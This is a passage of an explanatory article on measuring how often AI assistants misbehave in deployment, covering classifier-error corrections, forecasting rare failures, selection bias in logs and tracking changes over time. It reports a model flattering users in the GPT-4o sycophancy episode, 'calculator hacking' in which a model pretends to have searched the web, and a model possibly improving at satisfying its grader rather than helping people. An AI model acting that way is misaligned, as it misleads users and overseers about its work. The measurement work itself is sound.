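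Labelled examples must also resemble real traffic. A classifier may do better on a tidy test set than on rambling conversations, and correcting with the test set's error rates would then give the wrong estimate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their human-checked items from the same weighted sample as the other items. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan-Gladen formula once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example above, that ratio is over two thirds.

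Correcting a flag rate for low sensitivity may not work when the classifier misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model judge that checked agents carrying out transactions over several turns. The judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. No formula can recover the prevalence from a flag rate of zero. The paper also warns against precise corrections where the judge did flag something, because the judge's sensitivity was measured in failure patterns and the flag rate in turns.

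### Correcting with human labels

In prediction-powered inference, people label a random subsample of the records that a classifier has labelled, and the analyst measures how far the two sets of labels differ. Because the subsample comes from the traffic being studied, the analyst doesn't have to assume that error rates from an older test set still apply.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a refined version, PPI++:

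prevalence = human rate in subsample + *λ* × (model rate in all records − model rate in subsample)

The human labels provide the basic estimate. The term in brackets shows whether the subsample happened to contain unusually many or few records that the model flags. The analyst chooses *λ* to make the result as precise as possible.

Suppose the model flags 0.145% of a million conversations. In a random subsample of 20,000, it flags 0.150% and people find the behaviour in 0.060%. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 0.060 + (0.145 − 0.150) = 0.055%. But most of the model's flags are false and add noise, so the best value of *λ* is lower, at about 0.3, which gives roughly 0.058%.

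Prediction-powered inference improves precision only modestly when the behaviour is this rare. At a true prevalence of 0.05%, an estimate from human labels on 20,000 random conversations has a standard error of about 0.016 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference with the best *λ* reduces it to about 0.013, but *λ* = 1 would raise it to 0.023.

The developer can get a more precise estimate by combining human labels with stratified sampling. Staff could read all 1,450 flagged conversations and a random sample of 18,550 unflagged ones. They would then know the number of correctly flagged cases, and only the number of missed cases would be uncertain. The standard error would be about 0.005 percentage points, a third of what it would be if staff read 20,000 conversations chosen at random.

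All of these methods use human labels as the ground truth, but people disagree and make mistakes, and these formulas do not correct for that. Dobi and colleagues validated their model against the majority vote of three people and found that even this majority vote differs measurably from a single reviewer's labels.

### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many people show possible signs of a mental-health crisis when they use ChatGPT. Its estimates are some of the best-known prevalence figures for an AI system. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of the signs, had outside clinicians review them, and used a detection system to measure how often the signs appeared in real traffic.

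| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figures are shares of users and of messages, not of conversations. In the suicide row, the figure for users covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. One person may show several kinds of signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

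A small percentage of users can be many people. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.07% is 70,000 people and 0.15% is 150,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* refers to hundreds of thousands of users a week.

OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis, said that they "may change materially", and explained in a footnote that detecting enough of the real cases means accepting some false positives. But it did not report a sample size, a confidence interval, or the detection system's sensitivity or specificity. It also did not say whether it had corrected the figures for classifier errors.

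Sampling error is probably the smaller problem. A random sample of a million messages would contain about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania, which gives a standard error of about 10% of the estimate. OpenAI has enough traffic to take a much larger sample.

Classifier error could matter far more. Suppose the published 0.07% is an uncorrected flag rate. If the classifier caught every real case but wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users, the true figure would be about 0.02%. If it flagged no one wrongly but caught only 35% of real cases, the true figure would be 0.2%. Both are compatible with the published figure, and an outsider cannot narrow the range without the error rates.

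False positives especially distort estimates of the share of users if the company counts a person after one flagged message. With a false-positive rate of one message in 100,000, a person who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly counted. That is nearly as large as OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, though this error may not apply to its figure because OpenAI did not describe how it got from messages to users.

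Disagreement among clinicians adds some uncertainty too. OpenAI reports that experts agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. This figure does not measure errors in detecting distressed users, but it suggests that ground truth for such conversations is hard to establish.

People soon began citing the estimates in the debate over whether chatbots can worsen delusions, as Raicu does in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The estimates cannot settle that question, because a person may have been unwell before using ChatGPT and the figures include no comparison with people who don't use it.

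OpenAI also claimed that an update to its model reduced undesirable responses in real traffic by 65% for mental health and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. An estimate of relative change can be more reliable than an estimate of the rate itself if the classifier makes the same errors before and after the update. However, OpenAI used the same descriptions of good and bad responses to teach the model and to grade it, so the model may have improved more at satisfying the grader than at helping people.

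The test scores that accompanied the update do not measure prevalence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable responses in its mental-health test rose from 27% to 93%. OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying the remaining 7% by the number of distressed users would therefore greatly overestimate the number of bad responses.

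OpenAI expects its definitions and tools to change and says that future measurements may not be directly comparable to earlier ones. If its estimate for psychosis and mania later fell to 0.05%, that could mean that fewer users were in distress or that the company had improved its classifier.

### Forecasts checked against real traffic

OpenAI disclosed much more about its methods when it tried to predict misbehaviour rates before a model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last response from each and had the new model write a replacement. Another model graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team graded real traffic in the same way and compared the observed rates with the predicted ones.

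OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often behaviours would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases in the GPT-5 series. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 7 or 15. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly. In the 13 cases where the team could compare it with OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the tests did so in 7.

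The results for GPT-5.4 were more mixed. On the team's main measure, the simulation did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It also underestimated one behaviour by a factor of 21, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the real rate was 35.2. In this behaviour, which the team calls "calculator hacking", the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and the real software, which they think they can reduce.

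The forecast and observed rates could agree closely and both be wrong, because the same graders labelled both sets of conversations. A grader that wrongly flagged 10 harmless responses per 100,000 would raise both rates by about 10 per 100,000. The comparison therefore tests the simulation but not the graders, which have to be checked against human labels. The results also apply only to the traffic the team could use, which excluded business accounts, the API, temporary chats and users who had opted out of model improvement.

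This method still cannot measure rare behaviour. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling with weights as a possible remedy, but this would help only if the developer could guess which conversations were risky.

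### Extrapolating to deployment scale

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared in any test. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, they measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces a harmful answer. A developer can measure this probability even when every test answer was harmless, for instance by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful sentence.

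The forecast then works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, gives reason to expect a straight line for many distributions. In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.012%, a score of about −2.2. If the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in prompts, the highest score among 100,000 will be about −1.2. That is a probability of 3.6%, about 300 times higher.

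Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the team used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

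Some errors were very large, and the average error in the main test was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but these answers may not reflect what a model does when it can act.

The overall risk depends on every prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, not only the highest. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of a factor of 20 when they used 1,000 test prompts.

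The study extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and drew test and deployment prompts from the same source. Real deployments can be far larger, and people change their prompts when they learn what works.

Measuring elicitation probabilities for free-form answers requires generating thousands of answers to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 100 times more likely to write therefore counts as one hundredth of an answer. The same principle applies when weighting conversations sampled with unequal inclusion probabilities.

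This approach matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The team could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The approach requires access to the model's internals, so a developer can use it but an outside customer usually cannot.

Angell and colleagues also show that sampling one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, 313 harmful requests. When they took only the model's most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they took 10,000 varied answers per request, 74% produced at least one. Classifier error could explain part of this increase. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, if its errors were spread evenly. The team also found that harmless-looking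 changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a figure for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts of Jones and colleagues on real prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how likely each was to make a model begin its response with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times larger than the test set.

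Schwarzer and Niekum offer two explanations. The highest scores may not lie on a straight line, and if they curve upwards, the line will pass below the worst cases. Test prompts may also lack a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. If one prompt in 300 uses an especially effective attack, a test of 44 prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 900 will probably contain several. No method can predict how the model will respond to the rare prompts from the common ones alone. The original study may have done better because a model wrote all its prompts for each substance from one set of instructions, which probably made them more alike than prompts from real users.

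One proposed solution is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In one experiment, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version that changed the model very little reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. Without one, forecasts of how readily a model would reveal a secret password improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

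## Why a very large sample can still mislead

The prevalence estimates so far came from conversations that a developer had stored. These are only part of all use, and the rest may differ from them. A developer could therefore label every stored conversation correctly and still report the wrong rate for all use. Storing more conversations from the same sources would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

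### An exact formula for the error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked on this problem after an agency asked him whether to trust a 5% survey or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the gap between the average in the recorded data and the average in the whole population:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

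Here *f* is the share of conversations that the developer recorded, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across all conversations. The correlation *ρ* is between that quantity and an indicator that equals 1 if a conversation was recorded and 0 if it was not. If the quantity is whether a behaviour is present, its average is the prevalence *p* and *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The gap between the two averages equals the covariance of the quantity with being recorded, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of being recorded is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* therefore gives the correlation times √((1 − *f*)/*f*) times the standard deviation of the quantity. This formula is exact for any dataset, however the records were collected. It assumes that the recorded values are right, so classifier errors are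 a separate source of error.

Suppose people have a billion conversations with an assistant and the developer records half of them. The middle term is then 1. If the true prevalence of some behaviour is 2%, *σ* is 0.14, and a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of 0.0014, so the prevalence in the recorded half is 2.14%. A small difference in recording is enough to produce this correlation. A conversation with the behaviour had a 53.5% chance of being recorded, compared with 50% for conversations in general.

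A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would have a standard error of the same size (0.14/√10,000 = 0.0014). So the 500 million recorded conversations are worth about as much as a random sample of 10,000. In general, the effective sample size is roughly

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*²

An analyst who treated the 500 million as a random sample would report a standard error of about 0.0006 percentage points. The true prevalence would be more than 200 of those standard errors from the estimate.

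Meng applied the formula to a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in the survey was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, give an estimate only about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the true vote shares were known after the election. Nobody can calculate *ρ* from a dataset alone, because it contains no unrecorded cases to compare with the recorded ones. AI developers rarely have an equivalent of the election result to check their data against.

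For rare behaviours, even a correlation of 0.01 between a conversation showing the behaviour and being recorded can cause a large error. If the true prevalence is 0.05% and the developer records half of the conversations, that correlation would raise the recorded prevalence to about 0.072%, which is 45% too high. The error is easier to understand in terms of the chance of being recorded. The recorded rate equals the true rate multiplied by the chance that a conversation with the behaviour is recorded, divided by the chance for conversations in general. If people who misuse an assistant are half as likely as users in general to leave a record, the estimated rate of misuse will be half the true rate at any sample size.

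### What follows if nothing is known about the rest

An analyst can avoid guessing *ρ* by calculating the lowest and highest possible rates. Suppose a developer logs 70% of use and finds a behaviour in 2% of it. The logged part contributes 0.7 × 2% = 1.4% to the overall rate. The true rate is then between 1.4%, if the behaviour never occurs in the other 30%, and 31.4%, if it always occurs there. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

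The distance between the bounds always equals the unlogged share, here 30 percentage points. A larger sample of the logged conversations makes the 2% more precise but does not narrow that gap. The bounds are nearly useless for a rare behaviour but can be more informative about a common one. A developer that logs 70% of use and finds that 80% of the logged use is in English can conclude that English makes up at least 56% of all use.

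An analyst may reasonably assume that the rate of dangerous medical advice in unlogged conversations is between half and three times the logged rate, which would put the overall rate between 1.7% and 3.2%. That range is much more useful than one that allows for every unlogged conversation containing such advice, but it depends entirely on the assumption, which the analyst should publish beside it. It can also help to calculate how high the unlogged rate would have to be to produce a given overall rate. An overall rate of 5%, for example, would require an unlogged rate of 12%, six times the logged rate. Someone who knows the customers may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

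All of this requires the unlogged share, which developers have not published, so outsiders usually can't calculate even the widest bounds.

### Who is missing and who counts too much

The size and direction of the error depend on why some use goes unrecorded. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations with OpenAI's assistant, but left out people who had opted out of letting the company train on their messages. These people may well discuss more confidential matters than others do, for example if they are lawyers or therapists, but the sample can't show whether they do.

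The study also covered only consumer plans. A person with an account from her employer may use it for work and keep a free account for recipes, in which case the study would include only the recipes. So its finding that 73% of messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work applies only to consumer accounts, and the figure for all ChatGPT use is probably lower.

Heavy users count for more in any sample of messages. If ten people each send 100 messages a week and ninety each send 5, the ten send 1,000 of the 1,450 messages, so a random sample of messages mostly describes them. Chatterji and colleagues report that users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. The share of adult users under 26 could be smaller, since younger people may send more messages each.

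Sampling accounts instead of messages removes this effect but adds a smaller one, because one person may have two accounts under different email addresses. Logged-out visitors are even harder to count, because OpenAI identifies them by browser cookies and would count someone twice if she cleared her cookies.

Country and language matter because use varies so much between them. Anthropic publishes an index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. According to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026), the index was 6.40 for Australia, 0.96 for Brazil and 0.14 for Haiti after the June 2026 update. Use per working-age person was therefore about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti. If Claude gave much worse medical advice in Haitian Creole than in English, the worldwide average quality of its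 advice would hardly change.

Automated requests can far outnumber human ones in a sample of API calls. A software company testing its new product may send the same prompt 100,000 times overnight, and the sample would count each repeat as a separate request. Removing everything that looks automated would also remove some real use, because agents working for people also send requests quickly, at night and in regular patterns.

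People who misuse a system have the strongest reasons to leave no record. They can delete their conversations, open new accounts, or move to an open-weight model on their own machines. A study's exclusion rules can remove more of these people from the sample. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and accounts that had been banned or deactivated. This makes sense for a study of the economic uses of ChatGPT, but it would make an estimate of misuse far too low. Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve fraud and OpenAI has already banned the accounts behind four fifths of them. The measured rate would be 0.02%, and it would fall further as OpenAI got better at catching fraudsters.

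### Ratings and the sycophancy episode

Voluntary ratings are very selective, because most people never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Suppose half of an assistant's answers flatter the user and half contain unwelcome but correct criticism. If people rate 3% of the flattering answers and 1% of the critical ones, three quarters of the ratings will be for flattering answers. Collecting a billion ratings this way instead of a thousand would not change that proportion.

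On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users soon posted examples of the model praising them excessively and endorsing bad ideas, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company said it thought this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

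OpenAI's standard tests before the release also gave positive results, as did an experiment in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the model.

Selection explains only part of this failure. Even if every user had rated every answer, the ratings would have measured whether people liked an answer at the time, and people can like an answer that is bad for them. Meng's formula accounts for error from who gives a rating, but it doesn't account for error from a rating that measures the wrong thing. OpenAI also did not publish how much of the change came from the ratings rather than the rest of the update.

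### Different studies, different populations

Much of what outsiders know about the use of chat assistants comes from the ChatGPT study, Anthropic's Economic Index and public collections such as WildChat. The index began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which matched Claude conversations to a US government list of nearly 20,000 work tasks. Anthropic has published several editions since, and the June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) also covers Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office work. WildChat's data comes from a free chatbot built on OpenAI's models, whose users agreed to have their conversations published.

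| | ChatGPT study | First Economic Index paper | Economic Index, June 2026 | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Logged-in consumer accounts | Claude's free and Pro plans | Claude chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic | Visitors to one free chatbot |
| Main exclusions | Business plans, opt-outs, users who say they are under 18, deleted chats, banned accounts | Business and API customers, conversations without an occupational task, rare tasks | API traffic through cloud companies | Anyone who did not visit or did not agree |
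| Unit | One message from each sampled conversation | Conversation | Conversation or session | Conversation |
| Period | May 2024 to June 2025 | Mainly one week in December 2024 | Continuous daily sampling | 2023 to 2024 |

Unlike the data in the company studies, WildChat's conversations are open for anyone to read and reanalyze. But its users knew that strangers might read what they typed, and some may have come because the service was free or didn't require an OpenAI account. Treating their requests as typical of ChatGPT use would be risky.

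Selection also affects the checks on the company studies. Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers against human judgements on WildChat conversations. Handa and colleagues used Claude conversations on which users had submitted feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy lets staff read those. At the most detailed level, people judged the assigned task acceptable in 86% of 150 conversations. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that such conversations probably differ from ordinary use, but consider them more reliable than the public datasets. Both studies therefore measured error rates on volunteers' conversations, and the classifiers may do better or worse on everyone else's.

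### How much of AI use is programming?

Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming. For Claude, they cite the first Economic Index paper's figure of 33% of work-related conversations, about eight times as high. They say the gap arises partly because the users differ and partly because Anthropic's figure includes only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

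Among work-related ChatGPT messages, technical help fell from 18% in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. This category also includes mathematics and data analysis, so programming made up at most that share. Comparing only work-related use therefore shrinks the gap from a factor of eight to a factor of at least two or three. The denominators still don't match exactly, because 23% of the conversations that passed Anthropic's screening question were not work.

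The choice of unit, conversations or messages, may also affect the results. The team at OpenAI drew one message from each sampled conversation and adjusted its weights to match the total number of messages sent each day. The team doesn't mention weighting by conversation length when it describes the sampling. Without such a weight, a fifty-message conversation counts the same as a two-message one, and the results describe conversations more than messages. If programming conversations averaged ten messages and others averaged four, a 4.2% share of conversations would be 9.9% of messages.

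Counting accounts instead of conversations does not always change the result. Handa and colleagues worried that programmers might inflate the figures for computing by opening many short conversations, so they repeated the analysis by account. The shares of the different occupations barely changed.

The choice of product can reverse a finding, such as whether people mostly collaborate with AI or delegate to it. In the first paper, people worked with Claude in 57% of conversations, for instance by learning from it or revising a draft together, and handed over the task in 43%. In Anthropic's January 2026 edition, collaboration still accounted for just over half of conversations on the Claude website, but delegation dominated the API traffic.

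The June edition compares the same kind of work in different products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. Across all outputs, Anthropic attributed about two thirds of the difference in autonomy between the products to people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and the remaining third to a different mix of outputs.

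In a later Anthropic study of scientific research, the figure for data analysis depends on what is measured. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, while Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. The surveyed scientists ranked developing ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance for results. Each percentage may be correct, but only for the sessions or working time it measures.

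### Reweighting the records

Analysts usually correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the groups it under-represents. In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 respondents' answers to their usage. Only 12% were women. To describe a population that is half women, an analyst could give each woman a weight of about 4.2 and each man a weight of about 0.57.

Giving women half of the total weight would change some results. In the linked sample, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men after accounting for occupation, so the reweighting would lower the average share by nearly 3 points. It would also reduce precision, because half of the weight would go to the answers of about 1,160 women. The effective sample size would fall from 9,700 to about 4,100.

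Weighting can't make these women representative of women in general. They all use Claude, replied to a survey, and had at least five sessions in a window of a few weeks. The sample includes no women who tried Claude once and gave up, so an analyst can't give them more weight. Reweighting removes the bias only if, within each group, the people in the sample resemble those outside it.

Microsoft makes a more ambitious adjustment in its AI User Share measure, which estimates the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI tools. Microsoft starts from its own anonymised telemetry and adjusts for device access and for phone use, which its records cover less well. The resulting figures are comparable across well over a hundred economies, including many without regular surveys.

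The adjustment for phones matters most where few people own a computer. In a hypothetical country, 40% of working-age people have a computer, 40% have only a phone, and 20% have neither. Telemetry shows that 20% of the computer owners use AI. If people with only a phone are half as likely to use it, the national figure is 12%; if they are equally likely, it is 16%; and if they are twice as likely, it is 24%. The computer telemetry is the same in all three cases, so the adjustment needs evidence from another source.

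Anthropic's country index adjusts for population but not for which AI product people use. A country whose people mostly use another company's assistant will get a low score even if nearly everyone there uses AI. So although the index is a good measure of where Claude is popular, it is a poor measure of AI use overall.

### Asking people and following them

A survey can reach people whose use never enters a developer's records, including those who use a rival product or run a model at home. It can also supply the number missing from the worst-case bounds, which is the share of all use that the developer's logs cover. The developer can estimate this share by asking a random sample of adults which assistants they used last week and on what kind of account.

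People are less reliable on the details. They forget short conversations, and some may not want to admit that a chatbot wrote their essay. They also can't report a problem they didn't notice, so someone who followed dangerous medical advice without realising it was dangerous would answer "no" to a survey question about bad advice.

Collecting what people happen to say in public is a worse way to measure AI use than surveying a sample of them. For a 2025 ranking of generative AI uses, Marc Zao-Sanders gathered posts and articles from Reddit, Quora and elsewhere, and placed therapy and companionship first. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with their sample of ChatGPT messages, of which only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. People probably post more readily about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that shortened an email. Still, some emotional conversations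 may fall under other headings in OpenAI's scheme, such as health advice.

Inviting people at random does not guarantee representative respondents. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users to take a survey, but it warns that those who completed it may differ from those who did not. Managers made up 23% of respondents, although management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers may use Claude mostly for tasks other than managing, but they may also be keener to fill in surveys about the future of work.

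A recruited panel combines the two approaches. Researchers draw people at random from the population, as in a good opinion poll, and ask permission to record their AI use across all products for several months. Because the researchers chose whom to invite, they know each person's chance of being invited and can often compare those who agreed with those who refused.

Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their share of the data. In the example with a billion conversations, the 500 million logged records were as informative as a random sample of 10,000. A perfectly random panel that contributed 5,000 independent conversations should therefore get about a third of the weight in a combined estimate, even though the logs are 100,000 times larger.

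Real panels fall short of this. If one person in ten accepts the invitation, the panel has its own *ρ*, and people with something to hide are the most likely to refuse. Members may also behave differently because they know researchers are watching. Panels are also too small to measure rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a panel that records 100,000 conversations would contain one case on average.

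In data donation, people download their conversation history from the developer and give it to researchers. This is cheap, can cover months or years of past use, and requires only that the developer offer an export. It also lets outsiders study products whose developer publishes nothing. But donors decide whether to share their conversations after having them, when they know what the file contains. Someone who asked an assistant for help with tax fraud will probably delete that chat or not donate at all. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations before they began, so they couldn't base that decision on what the conversations contained, though some may have avoided sensitive topics.

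### When a rate changes

Suppose an assistant's measured rate of dangerous medical advice rises from one quarter to the next. The cause could be the latest model, but it could also be a change in who uses the assistant and for what, in which conversations the developer records, or in the classifier.

A change in users can raise the overall rate of bad advice even if the model treats each kind of conversation exactly as before. If bad advice occurs in 1% of medical conversations and 0.1% of others, and medical conversations grow from 10% to 20% of the total, the overall rate rises from 0.19% to 0.28%, an increase of nearly half. Comparing the rates within each kind of conversation would show that they had not changed.

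Chatterji and colleagues found that the work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. New users who sent fewer work-related messages could have caused the fall, so the researchers grouped users by when they had signed up. The share fell within each group too, and the earliest users followed the overall trend closely. The researchers concluded that the fall came mainly from existing users changing their behavior.

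This conclusion needs some care because the study could only follow what people did on consumer accounts. An early user whose employer bought ChatGPT for its staff in 2025 might move her work questions to the new account, which the study excluded. Her group would then appear to shift towards private use. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of all messages in a year, and the paper suggests that programmers may similarly have moved to agents and to software that uses the API. Although the work-related share of messages fell, the number of work-related messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day.

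Anthropic's data show the same kind of movement between products. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks on the Claude website fell from 24% to 19% of conversations. Anthropic (2026) attributes part of this change to programming work moving from the website to the API, where Claude Code makes up much of the traffic. The website figures alone could therefore overstate how much people's range of uses widened.

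A large sample can also mislead because of when it was taken. Early editions of the index used seven-day samples. Continuous sampling, introduced in June 2026, showed that personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A full week includes both weekdays and weekends, but it can still fall in an unusual period, such as tax season or the days before Christmas, which supplied most of the first paper's data.

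Excluding deleted chats and banned accounts from a sample can create a false trend, because older months have had more time to lose such records than recent ones. If fraudsters get banned within six months on average, last year's data will contain far fewer of them than last week's, and fraud will appear to be rising even if it is constant. Researchers can reduce this problem by always sampling conversations the same length of time after they took place, such as seven days.

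The developer can run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a few weeks to separate a change of classifier from a change in behaviour. It could also relabel old conversations with the new classifier, but if it deletes conversations after 30 days, it may have only the old labels left.

### Testing whether a change is real

Even with the same users and classifier, two samples will differ by chance. Before running a formal test, a developer chooses how often it may raise a false alarm and how likely it should be to catch a change of a given size. If a behaviour appears in 100 of 100,000 conversations in one month and 120 of 100,000 in the next, the difference of 20 is only 1.35 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The developer would need to label about 430,000 conversations in each month to detect an increase from 0.10% to 0.12% four times out of five, with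 a 5% false alarm rate. A developer who reports "no significant change" from smaller samples may have had little chance of detecting one.

In a very large sample, almost any difference is statistically significant, so it makes more sense to test whether a change is large enough to matter in practice. Repeated testing also needs a correction, because a developer that tests 20 behaviours every day at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a day.

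Comparing features of the inputs from two periods, such as topic, language and length, can show whether people are using the system differently. This test is cheap and quick because nobody has to judge the answers. Testing whether the system's performance has changed requires labels. An alarm from the input test is a reason to collect more labels, but it doesn't show that performance has dropped. Performance can also drop while the inputs stay the same. If a country changes its tax rules, for example, people may ask the same questions as before and get the same answers, which are now wrong.

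Neither test identifies the cause of a change. The cleanest way to find the effect of a new model is to give it to a random half of users and label data from both halves with the same classifier in the same week. However, this exposes those users to any flaws in the new model.

Replaying recorded conversations avoids that. To forecast misbehaviour before release, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had a new model rewrite the last response in old conversations. The same method can also help explain a change after release. The figures below are invented.

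| Conversations | Model that answers | Rate of bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| From March | Old | 0.10% |
| From March | New (replay) | 0.08% |
| From June | New | 0.12% |

The replay indicates that the new model lowered the rate by 0.02 percentage points on the same conversations, and that a change in the conversations added 0.04. The observed rate therefore rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which made the new model look worse. Replaying the June conversations with the old model would be a useful check, because the new model's effect may differ between the two sets of conversations.

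The effects of users and the model can never be completely separated, because people react to the model they have. If the new model answers medical questions more willingly, people may ask more such questions, and a replay of the March conversations would not show this. The recorded users also wrote their messages in reply to the old model, so replaying one response gives little evidence of where a long conversation with the new model would have led.

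Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and prices that have since changed. The developer has to simulate the result of each tool call, which may differ from what the real software would return. A replay also has the same gaps as the records it uses, so OpenAI's replays can't show how a new model changed behaviour for business or API customers.

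## What privacy and AI law allows and requires

Privacy law limits what a developer may keep or reuse, which causes some of the gaps in its records. The developer still has some other records only because another law or a court requires it to keep them.

Suppose a woman in France tells a chat assistant that her brother Marc, who drives the school bus in their village, has just learned that he has multiple sclerosis. She asks whether he must tell his employer. The developer stores the conversation under her account number and wants to include it in a study of how often the assistant gives dangerous medical advice.

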